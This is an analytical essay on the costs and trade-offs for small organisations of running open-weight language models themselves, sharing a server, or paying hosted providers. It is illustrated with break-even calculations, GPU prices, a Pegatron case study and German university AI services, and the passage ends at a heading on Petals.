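Small models are improving quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) calculates that the score of the best model for a 128 GB laptop rose from 10 to 47 on the older index between May 2024 and May 2026, and describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months. That doubling time means little, because a score of 40 doesn't represent twice the ability of a score of 20. A finding that is easier to interpret comes from Epoch, which reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, an office with one such GPU can now run a model roughly as capable as the best closed model of late 2025.

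### How far to trust the scores

Model developers run many of the published tests themselves, and Mozilla labels its comparison of open and closed models "mostly vendor-run". Developers' results can still be accurate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives Moonshot's own results as 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 39.4 per cent on HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis got 67 and 37 per cent on the same tests.

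The larger problem is that developers choose which tests to publish and can train their models on similar tasks. Amazon (2026) gives an unusually clear example in its announcement of Ergo:

| Model | DeepSWE, a common coding test | Amazon's own held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 |

Amazon took the held-out tasks from its own businesses and kept their data out of training. Open models scored above Opus on the common test but 20 to 27 points below it on the held-out tasks. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which makes Opus, and Amazon's tasks may suit Ergo better than Kimi. Still, Amazon had little to gain from showing its own new model so far behind.

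Published scores also usually come from tests of the developer's original model, while a small group is likely to download a quantised copy. In *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the model that scored 47 fit on the laptop only when quantised to about 2 bits per weight, which could well make it perform worse than the original.

### What is good enough for ordinary work

None of the nine tests in the new index mainly measures how well a model summarises a letter, translates a leaflet or drafts a reply. Coding and science make up half of the index. A 38-point gap is therefore poor evidence that a one-GPU model will write bad letters. On AutomationBench-AA, another of the index's tests of knowledge work, the two one-GPU models scored 48 and 53 per cent, compared with 78 for the best closed model. This gap is serious, but smaller than the overall scores suggest. Only 17 per cent of developers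 in Mozilla's survey named weak performance as an obstacle, which suggests that developers are fairly satisfied with open models in general.

Agent Arena, a public ranking, compares how well models perform as agents on people's own tasks. It uses signs such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands to estimate how much better or worse each model does than the average. 问舟 reports that after more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model, was 5.1 per cent better than average, ranking first among open models and thirteenth overall. People who try out new agents are probably not typical office workers, and the result can't be applied to a model a hundredth of the size.

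Small models are far more reliable when the prompt contains the answer than when they answer from memory. Summaries and translations start from text that the user supplies, and mySociety got useful results on this kind of work from a model with only 7 billion parameters. On a test of factual knowledge, Nanbeige got 12 per cent of the questions right and 17 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the other 71 per cent, so it was wrong more often than right when it did answer. The test leaves out questions that most models can answer, so it would do better on everyday facts, but a benefits adviser should still give a small model the current rules instead of relying on its memory.

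The effect of using a weaker model also depends on whether someone checks its work. Suppose, hypothetically, that an office drafts 100 letters a week, and that a closed model gets two wrong while an open one gets six wrong. If staff already read every draft and take ten minutes to rewrite a bad one, the open model adds 40 minutes of work a week. If nobody reads the drafts, four more people a week receive a letter with mistakes in it.

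Small differences in reliability grow when a model works through many steps alone. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 67 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it will do so about 36 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why a five-point difference on the old index went with a much larger one at Pegatron. Peng and colleagues found that 75 per cent of code changes there with the open model were repairs, compared with 46 per cent with the closed one.

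An office can learn more by testing models on its own past work than from any index. It could give 50 old tasks to two models and have staff pick the better result without knowing which model wrote it. With an Elo gap of 92, the stronger model would win about 31 or 32 of the tasks, which is close to what two equal models could produce by chance. With the gap between Qwen and the best closed model on AA-Briefcase, it would win about 46. If staff can't see a difference after 50 tasks, the weaker model is probably good enough for that kind of work.

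The office can usually run this trial through a hosted service before it buys any hardware. Nanbeige had no confirmed public hosted service when Artificial Analysis tested it, so trying it would mean renting a GPU. An office that plans to run a quantised copy should test that copy, not the original.

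## What it costs one organisation to run its own model

An office that finds a small model good enough still has to decide whether to buy a machine to run it. Hardware costs a lot upfront and little afterwards, while a provider charges little at first but keeps charging for as long as the office uses the service. The break-even time is the number of months until the total cost of owning the hardware falls below the total cost of buying the same usage from a provider.

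### The break-even formula

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, compared nine open-weight models with the prices of leading closed ones. Their method comes down to one formula:

break-even time in months = hardware cost ÷ (monthly provider bill − monthly electricity)

If the provider's bill is no higher than the cost of electricity for running the model yourself, the hardware never pays for itself. In the study, small models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, broke even in 0.3 to 3 months, and larger models took longer. The table gives some of the results at 2025 prices, which are now badly out of date.

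| Model | Hardware | Cost in 2025 | Tokens a month at full use | Break-even in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | One RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 127 million | 0.3–2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One A100 | $15,000 | 120 million | 2.3–17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Two A100s | $30,000 | 139 million | 3.9–30.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | Four A100s | $60,000 | 253 million | 4.3–34 |
| Kimi K2 | Sixteen A100s | $240,000 | 507 million | 8.7–69.3 |

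The RTX 5090 is a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory, and the A100 is a data-centre GPU with 80 GB. The shortest time for each model comes from comparing it with Claude 4 Opus, which then cost $75 per million output tokens, and the longest from comparing it with GPT-5, which cost $10.

The first row shows how the formula works. Pan and colleagues assume that the card produces 200 tokens a second for eight hours a day. They write that a month has 20 working days, but their total of 127 million tokens implies 22. They count a third of these tokens as input and two thirds as output, so using GPT-5 for them would have cost about $897. Electricity costs $15 a month, and $2,000 ÷ ($897 − $15) gives 2.3 months.

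That result holds only if the organisation needs 127 million tokens a month. Ten staff who each send 15 requests a day, at 3,000 tokens per request, use about 10 million a month, or 8 per cent of what the card could produce. The same usage would cost $71 a month with GPT-5. After $15 for electricity, the card saves $56 a month and takes 36 months to pay for itself. A lightly used card draws less power than this assumes, but even with free electricity it would take 28 months.

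Pan and colleagues recommend small models to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and give a break-even time of 0.3 to 3 months for these models. But by their own formula, such a firm would need about three years or more to break even if its alternative was GPT-5.

They also leave out the computer that the card goes into. A 32-billion-parameter model at 8 bits leaves no room on the card for a conversation, so the buyer would need a more heavily quantised copy. But their estimate of the card's speed is cautious. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, measured 4,678 output tokens a second on an RTX 5090 when an 8-billion-parameter model answered 64 short requests at once. That speed comes from batching, which doesn't help an office that sends one request every few minutes.

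Knoop and Holtmann's own break-even times vary just as much with use. Against GPT-5 nano, a cheap closed model, a $2,000 card paid for itself in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day. At one million, it took 8,772 days, or 24 years. They describe 30 million a day as typical of a small team or department with moderate use, but the ten staff in the example use less than half a million.

### The same card at late-2026 prices

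Graphics card prices rose by 35 per cent in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). For an RTX 5090, $5,000 is now on the low side. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) put the cheapest one in Germany at over €5,200 in September, about two and a half times the list price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* shows a similar rise in dollars, and its *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reports resellers asking as much as $9,500.

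GPT-6.2 Sol is a reasonable choice for the provider's side of the comparison. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI recommends it for everyday work. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

The mix of input and output tokens also affects the cost, because output costs five times as much as input. Pan and colleagues assume twice as much output as input, but summarising a ten-page report takes more input than output. Coding agents use an even higher share of input, and at Pegatron over 99 per cent of tokens were input. The calculation below assumes that nine tenths of tokens are input. Models that reason at length before answering produce more output, so some offices will fall between the two assumptions.

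Pan and colleagues also leave the cost of staff time to future research. If looking after the machine takes three hours a month more than managing an account with a provider, and staff time costs $40 an hour, that adds $120 to the monthly cost of owning the machine.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Break-even at 10 million tokens a month | Break-even at 127 million tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
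| 2025 prices for the card and GPT-5 | 36 months | 2.3 months |
| The card costs $5,000 | 90 months | 5.7 months |
| The alternative is GPT-6.2 Sol | 86 months | 5.5 months |
| Nine tenths of the tokens are input | 390 months | 15 months |
| The machine takes three staff hours a month | Never | 23 months |

At 10 million tokens a month, the office's bill for GPT-6.2 Sol is $28, less than the cost of an hour of staff time. Even with a donated card, running its own model would cost the office more if maintenance took one extra hour a month.

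The heavier user does better, but the 23-month figure still makes the card look better than it should, because GPT-6.2 Sol is a far stronger model than any that fits on the card. For an office satisfied with a small model, a cheap closed model is a fairer comparison. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, as Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. At these prices, 127 million tokens cost about $18, only $3 more than the card's electricity.

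The formula also assumes that the provider's price stays the same until the card pays for itself. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent on July 30, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's developer forum. Less than two months later it released GPT-6 Luna at no more than half the reduced price. The expected savings from a card bought in early July to avoid paying for Luna would have fallen by at least 90 per cent by the end of September.

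If the heavier user's bill of $355 for GPT-6.2 Sol instead falls by about 6 per cent a month, the rate implied by the OECD's estimate of quality-adjusted prices, it would drop below the $135 a month that the owner spends on electricity and staff after 17 months. By then the owner would have saved about $1,600, and would never recover the full $5,000. This calculation somewhat understates the case for owning, because owners can download better weights for the same card as they come out and may be able to sell it later. Anyone who bought an RTX 5090 at list price in 2025 could probably sell it at a profit today, but it would be unwise to count on that happening again.

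Many small offices pay for subscriptions instead of tokens. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft hosted on Hugging Face, puts the usual price at $20 to $30 per person per month. Ten subscriptions at $25 cost $250 a month, so replacing them with a $5,000 card and $135 a month in running costs would pay off after about 43 months. Paying by the token could save the office more, and sooner, but staff would need another app to replace the subscription's.

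### What Pegatron paid

These calculations assume that both models use the same number of tokens and do equally good work. Neither assumption was true in a comparison based on real software development, which Peng and colleagues published in July 2026.

Sheng-Wei Peng, the first author, was the only developer in the study. He worked on the same production code for two consecutive 28-day periods, beginning on May 11. In the first, he used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the second, he used GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2 on Pegatron's own GPUs, through Opencode, an open-source agent.

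| Cost over 28 days | Claude from the provider | GLM on a dedicated machine | GLM on a shared allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8,785 | $10,752 | $2,560 |
| Power, support staff and space | – | $893 | $893 |
| Developer's time on repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $14,051 | $5,859 |

Nobody billed Pegatron for the GLM computing, so Peng and colleagues estimated its cost from a market rent of $16 an hour for four GPUs. They assigned Peng either all 672 hours in the period or 160 hours, a normal working month. The 160-hour figure is an accounting convention, because his agents also ran outside working hours. GLM would cost more than Claude if Peng's fair share of the GPU time exceeded about 405 hours.

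The dedicated column applies to a small organisation with its own machine, but the organisation would probably pay more for support than the table shows. Pegatron's figure includes only $30 for an engineer because about 100 developers share one engineer, who costs $3,125 a month.

Repairs also became more common, rising from 45.9 per cent of 246 code changes with Claude to 74.9 per cent of 367 with GLM. A change counted as a repair if its description contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". The two periods produced similar amounts of code, about 76,000 and 80,000 new lines, but the longest unbroken run of repairs grew from 18 to 58. Peng and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each repair at $35 an hour. On that basis, the extra repairs cost far less than the shared allocation saved.

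### How prompt caching changes the bill

Claude processed 15.3 billion tokens, 17 times as many as GLM, and would have cost $77,059 without prompt caching. A coding agent sends the whole conversation again with every request, including the instructions and any files it has read. With prompt caching, the server keeps the intermediate results for text it has already processed, so if the next request begins with the same text, it processes only what is new.

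Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens for new input, $6.25 for storing text in the cache and $0.50 for reusing it. Claude Code reused 99.3 per cent of its input, so the average price fell to $0.57 per million tokens. GLM cost $2.83 per million even on the shared allocation. Anthropic was therefore much cheaper per token, and its bill was higher only because Claude Code used so many more tokens.

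GLM's server also reused 86.4 per cent of its input. This reuse makes replies faster and leaves room for more users, but it doesn't change what an owner pays for the machine.

Caching can also cut costs for ordinary offices. Suppose a benefits charity includes the same 20,000-token guide with each of 1,000 questions a month. Without caching, processing the guide with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $40 a month. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes and $0.10 per million to reuse it. If the charity has to store the guide again for 100 of the questions because nobody has used it recently, the total is about $6.80. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) points out that cached input and discounts for work that can wait both raise the amount of use at which self-hosting becomes cheaper. Calculations that use only the list price therefore overstate the financial case for self-hosting.

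### How far to trust the Pegatron result

Peng compared two complete set-ups that differed in the model, the agent software and the place where the model ran, so the results can't show how much any one part contributed. Anthropic builds Claude Code for its own models, while Opencode has to work with many, so Opencode may have caused some of GLM's repairs. GLM also ran at 4 bits, and nobody tested an unquantised version.

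Some of the differences between the periods favoured GLM. Large changes made up 35 per cent of changes with Claude, but only 23 per cent with GLM. In the Claude period, 42 per cent of the repairs were to the testing system, and many of these were unrelated to anything Claude had written. Peng also used GLM second, when he knew the code better. He knew what the study was testing, and nobody can tell from one developer how others would have fared.

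All three authors work for Pegatron, a hardware maker that benefits when companies buy machines. That is a reason for caution about the 160-hour allocation, on which the whole saving depends. It matters less for the finding about repairs, which reflects badly on Pegatron's own machines.

Peng and colleagues list a hosted price for GLM-5.2 of $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, but they do not calculate what their own usage would have cost at that price, which is the most useful comparison for a small organisation. The 906 million tokens that GLM processed would have cost about $1,283, before any discount for cached text. That is half the cost of the shared allocation and about an eighth of the cost of the dedicated machine.

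### The price of hosted open-weight services

Hosted open-weight services are usually the real rival on price, because they run the same models on machines that stay much busier.

The table compares hosted prices with the cost of renting a suitable machine for 176 working hours, again with input making up nine tenths of the tokens. The GLM-5.2 figures come from Peng and colleagues. The others come from the draft of *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, whose early-2026 prices are only a rough guide.

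| Model | Hosted price per million tokens (input / output) | Hosted bill for 10 million tokens | Rent for 176 hours | Monthly use at which they cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next, 80 billion parameters | $0.15 / $1.20 | $2.55 | $440 | 1.7 billion tokens |
| GLM-5.2, 753 billion parameters | $1.40 / $4.40 | $17 | $2,816 | 1.7 billion tokens |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 685 billion parameters | $0.56 / $1.68 | $6.72 | $3,520 | 5.2 billion tokens |

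The ten-person office would have to use at least 170 times as many tokens before renting a machine made sense. Buying one wouldn't help much. The draft estimates $15,000 to $20,000 for a server that can run Qwen3 Next and $150,000 to $200,000 for one that can run DeepSeek V3.2.

A small model can also need heavy use before owning the hardware is cheaper than paying for hosting. *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026) examined a transport system that analysed images 200 times an hour, day and night. A hosted open-weight model did this for $29 a month, and owning the hardware would have been cheaper only above 309 queries an hour. For text queries to an 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold was 2,684 an hour.

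*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a rented A100 GPU that cost $2,241 a month. The GPU would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to match a provider that charges $0.60 per million. The paper estimates that even at 70 per cent utilisation it could process only about 288 million, so each token would cost 13 times as much as the provider charges.

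That estimate seems too low for a machine with many users. It works out at about 157 tokens a second, but Olympio and colleagues measured more than 20 tokens a second for each of 200 simultaneous users, or over 4,000 in total. At that rate the GPU would easily pass 3.7 billion tokens a month, though not the 14.9 billion needed to match a price of $0.15. Few small organisations have 200 people using a model at once, let alone through the night, so the lower estimate is probably closer to the output they would get.

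### When owning is cheaper

On cost alone, owning hardware suits work that keeps a machine busy nearly all the time. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant with so much traffic that a closed model would cost about $6 million a year at list price, compared with $200,000 for the owners' hardware and power, excluding engineers' pay. If a hosted open-weight service cost a tenth as much as the closed model, or $600,000 a year, owning would still be cheaper as long as the engineers cost less than $400,000 a year.

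Running a small model on a single card can also save money on bulk processing. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, an RTX 5090 running an 8-billion-parameter model could handle roughly 0.8 requests a second, each with a prompt of about 8,200 tokens and a reply of about 500. At that rate, it could process about 509,000 documents in a working month. Processing them with GPT-6 Luna would cost $547, so a $5,000 card with $135 a month in running costs would pay for itself in 12 months. OpenAI takes 40 per cent off jobs that can wait eight hours, which would extend the payback period to 26 months.

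If the card ran day and night, it could process about two million documents a month and would pay for itself in two to four months. This is close to Pan and colleagues' headline result, so a short break-even time is possible for someone with enough work. A small organisation might have that much work while it sorts an archive or a large leak of documents, but renting a GPU for a few weeks would then be better.

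Owning also makes sense when the organisation already has a suitable machine. mySociety ran its 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop that had cost it nothing extra, so the model only had to save more than the cost of the electricity and staff time it used. The same is true for a design studio whose graphics cards are idle overnight. Those savings would not justify buying a new card in either case, because they are enough only when the hardware is already paid for.

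Some organisations need a model that no host sells by the token, perhaps because they have trained it further on their own records. They can rent a whole GPU or buy one. Buying a $5,000 card becomes cheaper than renting at the $0.80 an hour that mySociety paid after about 7,000 hours of use, allowing for the owner's electricity. That takes nearly ten months if the model runs continuously, 40 months if it runs only in office hours, and far longer if it runs one afternoon a week.

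## Sharing one server among several organisations

A ten-person office uses about 8 per cent of a $2,000 card's capacity, and at 2025 prices the card would take three years to pay for itself. If the office shared the card with eleven similar offices, the twelve would together use 120 million tokens a month, which is nearly the card's full capacity, and each would pay about $167 towards it. The same usage on GPT-5 would cost them about $848 a month in total, so after $15 a month for electricity, the card would pay for itself in 2.4 months.

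That calculation needs the same corrections as the one for a single office. It also needs to include a spare machine, which a dozen organisations relying on one server will probably want, and the time someone spends handling their accounts, passwords and questions.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Each office's share of the hardware | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prices for the card and GPT-5 | $167 | 2.4 months |
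| A $5,000 card replaces GPT-6.2 Sol, and nine tenths of tokens are input | $417 | 16 months |
| The machine takes three staff hours a month, at $40 an hour | $417 | 25 months |
| The group buys a spare card | $833 | 50 months |
| The members' accounts and questions take three more hours a month | $833 | 10 years |

Sharing a server still helps by spreading the cost of maintenance. A single office that counted three hours of maintenance a month as a cost would never recover the price of the card, while twelve offices sharing it would do so in about two years, because each would pay for only 15 minutes of that work a month. But a spare card and some extra administration would cancel most of that benefit.

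Instead of buying a spare card, the group could keep an account with a hosted open-weight service as a backup. If the card failed for a week, the twelve offices would need about 27 million tokens, which would cost about $7 at the early-2026 hosted price of Qwen3 Next. But at that price they could use the hosted service all the time for about $31 a month in total, and get a larger model than the card can hold. A dozen small offices therefore need a reason other than money to share a machine, such as keeping confidential text away from outside companies.

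### Peak hours, queues and batching

The twelve offices send about 1,800 requests a day. A card that produces 200 tokens a second takes 15 seconds over a request of 3,000 tokens, so it can handle 1,920 in eight working hours. That sounds like enough, but requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and the card handles them one at a time, the average wait is:

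wait = time per request × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Sharing the card among more offices lowers the cost of each token but lengthens the wait. With twelve offices, the card is 94 per cent utilised and people wait 225 seconds on average, compared with about 13 seconds if only six offices shared it.

A morning rush is worse. If half the day's requests came between 9 and 11 am, the card would receive 900 and finish 480, so the last request in the queue at 11 would wait an hour and three quarters.

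Batching removes most of this problem because the machine's total output grows as more people join. Each person's speed is that total divided by the number of simultaneous users. According to *Deployment and Inference*, a technical guide from Harvard's Kempner Institute, continuous batching alone can multiply output several-fold. The software adds new requests as earlier ones finish, without waiting for the whole batch to end.

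Knoop and Holtmann's RTX 5090 gave 64 simultaneous requests about 73 tokens a second each, whereas splitting a fixed 200 tokens a second among them would give each about three. A larger model would be slower, but twelve offices will rarely have 64 requests running at once. If they send 450 requests an hour during the morning rush and each takes 30 seconds, an average of about four will be running at any moment (450 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 3.75).

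Long documents fill the key-value cache and can still crowd out other users, as can agents. ESIIL warns that one person using an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of calls to the model, and a member with an archive to sort could keep the card busy for days.

### Quotas and priorities

Quotas stop one member from using all the server's capacity. An example in GWDG's *SAIA (API Management)*, the documentation for a service that German universities share, allows one user 10 requests a minute, 200 an hour, 400 a day and 3,000 a month. The per-minute limit prevents bursts, and the monthly limit restrains steady heavy use. The ten-person office sends about 3,300 requests a month, so an allowance of this size would run out a few days before the month ended.

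Counting requests is crude, because a one-line question uses as much of the quota as a hundred-page report. In April 2026, GWDG was planning to count tokens instead.

A fixed quota can also waste capacity by turning people away when the machine is idle. To avoid this, the server can let anyone use spare capacity but put urgent questions ahead of bulk work when it gets busy. GWDG sends users with thousands of queries to a separate queue, where jobs run when there is room. A small group could simply run its bulk jobs at night.

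It also helps if members work at different times. A card running day and night could handle 5,760 requests instead of 1,920, but twelve charities in the same town mostly keep the same hours. Adding a member that works outside those hours, such as an out-of-hours clinic, would use more of the card's capacity.

### sllm's attempt to fill a server with strangers

In April 2026, a service called sllm offered developers places on a rented server. Its operator wrote in *Show HN* (jrandolf, 2026), a launch post on the forum Hacker News, that running DeepSeek V3 took eight H100 GPUs at about $14,000 a month, while most developers needed only 15 to 25 tokens a second. The server had 465 places at $40 a month, and nobody would pay until the group filled. A full group would bring in $18,600 a month, and 350 members would cover the rent.

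Giving 465 people 20 tokens a second each would take 9,300 tokens a second. One critic in the discussion put the server's peak at about 3,000, or about 6.5 each. Another claimed that each person would get about 1.5 if everybody used it at once. Neither gave a source. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because even 2 each would take only 930 tokens a second in total. Eight data-centre GPUs with good batching seem likely to exceed that, since Olympio and colleagues got over 4,000 from a single older GPU, though with a far smaller model. But even 6.5 is only about a third of the speed sllm advertised.

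The members were never all going to use the server at once. jrandolf replied that someone who has a chatbot open all day is generating text for only part of that time. If the server could produce 3,000 tokens a second, 150 members, or 32 per cent, could generate text at once at the advertised speed. People who chat would rarely reach that share, but developers who leave agents running day and night could easily reach it, and an offer of unlimited tokens was bound to attract them.

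The price was a bigger problem. A member who used 20 tokens a second nonstop for a month would get 52 million tokens for $40. One commenter pointed out that $40 would buy 105 million tokens from the same model through OpenRouter, to use at any time.

No group had filled by April 4, and by April 7 jrandolf had cancelled them all. People had signed up but left while waiting for others to join. The new offer was for groups of 80, at about $50 a month per member, using Qwen 3.5 at 61 tokens a second. jrandolf put this at a tenth of the usual cost, comparing it with a host that charged around $3.20 per million tokens. But that assumes each member generates tokens nonstop, which comes to 158 million a month. Anyone using fewer than about 16 million a month would pay less at the host, and the ten-person office uses 10 million.

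sllm's difficulty in filling a group says little about organisations that already know each other. Twelve charities with the same funder could agree to start on the same day. They would still face the same hosted prices.

### Two services that German universities share

Sharing works on a much larger scale at German universities. GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, launched Chat AI in February 2024. It looks like ChatGPT but runs mostly open-weight models on GWDG's own machines. *Souveräne KI-(Grund)versorgung in Deutschland* (Kunkel, 2025), a talk by one of the people behind the service, reports more than 700,000 users at over 400 institutions. The open-weight models are free for all users, according to GWDG's *Chat AI*. In September 2026 these models included GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B.

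The average user sends about one request a day. Kunkel plans on 20 GPUs for every 50,000 users, or 2,500 people per GPU. sllm planned on 58 people per GPU, and its critics thought that was far too many. A GPU can serve many more students than developers, because a student's one question a day occupies it for a few seconds, while a developer's agent may occupy it all night. Kunkel expects use to rise to ten requests a day per user, so 2,500 people per GPU may prove too many.

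Kunkel also estimates what a similar service would cost for all 3.6 million students and staff at German universities. Over six years, hardware would cost €18 million, running costs would be €6 million, and eight staff would cost €4.8 million. The total of €28.8 million comes to €1.33 per person per year.

That figure is probably too low. The budget pays for eight people, yet the work Kunkel lists includes contracts, legal compliance, security, data protection and publicity, and he estimates that turning a prototype into a production service takes over ten times the effort. GWDG was also seeking money for the plan, which gave it a reason to keep the figure small. But even at ten times the price, the service would cost each person about €13 a year, less than one month of a typical subscription.

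Chat AI's funding is less secure than its size suggests. According to Kunkel's talk, the service had €23 million in project funding until December 2027. Three months later, Academic Cloud (2025), the platform through which universities access it, wrote that funding for the AI services was secure only until June 30, 2026, and that discussions about what would follow were under way. The service was still running in September 2026.

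North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, has a second service. TU Dortmund's *„Inferenz NRW“ ist gestartet* announced that all the state's universities could use shared models, including Mistral Small 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, from April 1, 2026. The state's science ministry pays, so the universities can use the models at no further cost "until further notice". They reach the models through KI:connect, a common interface that RWTH Aachen University built for the others. When the ministry announced KI:connect, it expected the interface to be open to 36 public universities with about 607,000 students (MKW NRW, 2025).

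Both services started with public money, an existing computing centre and staff who already ran large machines, all of which a group of charities would lack. They show that sharing is technically sound and cheap per person, but are weaker evidence that a dozen small organisations could do it themselves.

### What the members have to agree on

If one member buys the server, the others are in effect that member's customers. An association or cooperative can own it for everyone, but then needs officers, accounts and probably insurance. Kunkel proposes an association for the community around Chat AI, partly so that no company can buy up its work.

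Splitting the cost equally is simplest, but a member that rarely uses the server may resent paying as much as one that uses it all day. Charging by the token fixes that but discourages members from using a machine they have already paid for. Academic Cloud charges by the size of the institution. Its price list, *Ein Baukasten für Academia*, gives the basic package as about €261 a year for up to 30 users and €11,793 for up to 30,000. An institution with 30 users therefore pays €8.71 per person, and one with 30,000 pays €0.39. This is reasonable if each member requires some fixed work, such as contracts and support, but it is hard on the smallest members.

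Any paid extras need a spending limit that the software enforces. GWDG's *Commercial Models* warns that for some kinds of paid access, nothing technical prevents the bill from exceeding the monthly budget. A university can absorb an unexpected bill more easily than a charity can.

The arrangement can collapse if a few members leave. Spread over three years, the $5,000 card costs $139 a month, and electricity and three hours of staff time bring the monthly total to $274. Twelve offices would pay $23 each, compared with the $28 each would spend on GPT-6.2 Sol. If three leave, the remaining nine would pay $30 each and could save money by switching to GPT-6.2 Sol too. The agreement should therefore require enough notice to find a replacement and set how much a departing member gets back. If the card loses its value evenly over three years, an office's $417 share of its price would be worth $278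 after one year.

Members also need to keep their data separate. Each should have its own access key and document store, and the server should not reuse cached text across members, because an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. Whoever administers the machine can usually read anything it stores, so the best protection is to store very little. In its *Data Privacy Notice*, GWDG promises to keep requests to its own models only while processing them. When it forwards requests to models hosted by Microsoft, it leaves out the sender's details but does not filter the text, so Microsoft also receives any name typed into a request.

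Sharing a server also requires a contract with its operator. According to GWDG's *Institutional Access to AI Services*, an institution signs a performance agreement and a data-processing contract, and names its data protection officer. It can also decide which models its staff and students may use. A US clinic on a shared server would generally need a business associate agreement with the operator, much as it would with OpenAI.

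Acceptable-use rules can mostly be short. Marburg University makes people complete an introductory module on generative AI before they use GWDG's services. The University of Giessen's *Terms of Use* for its own AI service make users responsible for what they type in and how they reuse the output, which they must check for errors and discrimination. A group of charities would also have to decide who may read the logs if someone suspects misuse, though keeping logs for this purpose conflicts with the aim of storing very little.

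Members will find it harder to agree on who is responsible for failures. A volunteer who looks after the server on Thursday evenings can't promise to repair it on a Monday morning, and probably couldn't pay if patient records leaked. The members should at least write down how quickly someone will respond, who tells the people affected by a leak, and who bears the cost. ESIIL thinks a single research lab can often maintain a small server, but a service for a whole university needs a professional platform. Twelve organisations may have no more users than one lab, but each has its own legal duties.

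### When a shared service becomes one more provider

Chat AI's users have already had some of the problems that customers of large providers complain about. In May 2024, GWDG withdrew OpenAI's models from most users outside Lower Saxony, its home state. GWDG's *Changes to Chat AI Model Availability* gives a limited budget for external services as the reason. On May 18, 2026, GWDG's *Introduction of usage restrictions for external AI models* announced limits on how much each organisation could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The limits took effect a week later, and organisations could first see them four days before that. By comparison, Anthropic gives its customers 30 days' notice of a price rise.

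These changes affected only closed models that GWDG buys from other companies. GWDG kept offering its own open-weight models to everyone, but it retires those too. GWDG's *AI Community Meeting* (2026) reports the removal of the Qwen 3 series, and explains that GWDG can't offer the newest models quickly because testing takes staff time and some models need better hardware. GLM-5.1, for example, needs eight H200 GPUs. A researcher who wants a model to stay the same for three years has less control here than on their own machine.

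A shared service can also depend on outside suppliers. Academic Cloud had to cut back its shared editor for scientific documents after what it called a "sudden change" in the pricing policy of Overleaf, the company that makes the software.

Unlike a large provider, Chat AI gives its users some say. They vote on which models to host, and GWDG holds monthly meetings to explain its decisions. At the April meeting, GWDG prioritised long-term support and reliability over having the newest models, which suits organisations that don't want to keep retesting their prompts.

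Voting on models doesn't determine who controls the budget, however. Kunkel thinks that whoever pays must have a say, which works well when members pay. But when a ministry pays, as with Inferenz NRW, the same principle gives the ministry the final decision, and a university that relies on the free service can do little if the funding stops.

German universities disagree about how far to centralise. Kunkel doubts that every university, or every state, can sustain its own service, because each would need to duplicate scarce staff. Sexauer, in *Inferenz ist nicht alles*, an opinion piece from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, calls a single central system a strategic dead end and argues for several services that cooperate and compete. Kunkel has the better argument on cost, but if all 3.6 million people used one service, one failure or budget cut could affect every university at once.

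KI:connect may offer a compromise, because it separates the interface from the machines that run the models. It can send requests to GWDG's models as well as to the state's own. If one host closed, the universities could move to another without teaching everyone a new program. Chat AI's users have similar protection, since its software is open source, its API follows the same standard as OpenAI's, and other hosts can run the same weights.

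A dozen charities could copy much of this at little cost by using standard software and keeping a reserve account with a hosted service. They would also need a second person who can run the server, because if only one administrator knows the passwords and how the system is set up, the other eleven organisations depend on that person at least as much as they did on a company.

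## Combining members' own computers over the internet

A group with nobody to run a shared server could use the computers its members already own. The members can split one large model between their machines, so that each machine does part of the work on every token. This lets them run a model too big for any one member's computer, but it is slow. Alternatively, each machine can hold a whole, smaller model, and the network sends each request to a free machine. This is much faster, but it limits the group to models that fit on a single member's computer.

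### How Petals splits a model

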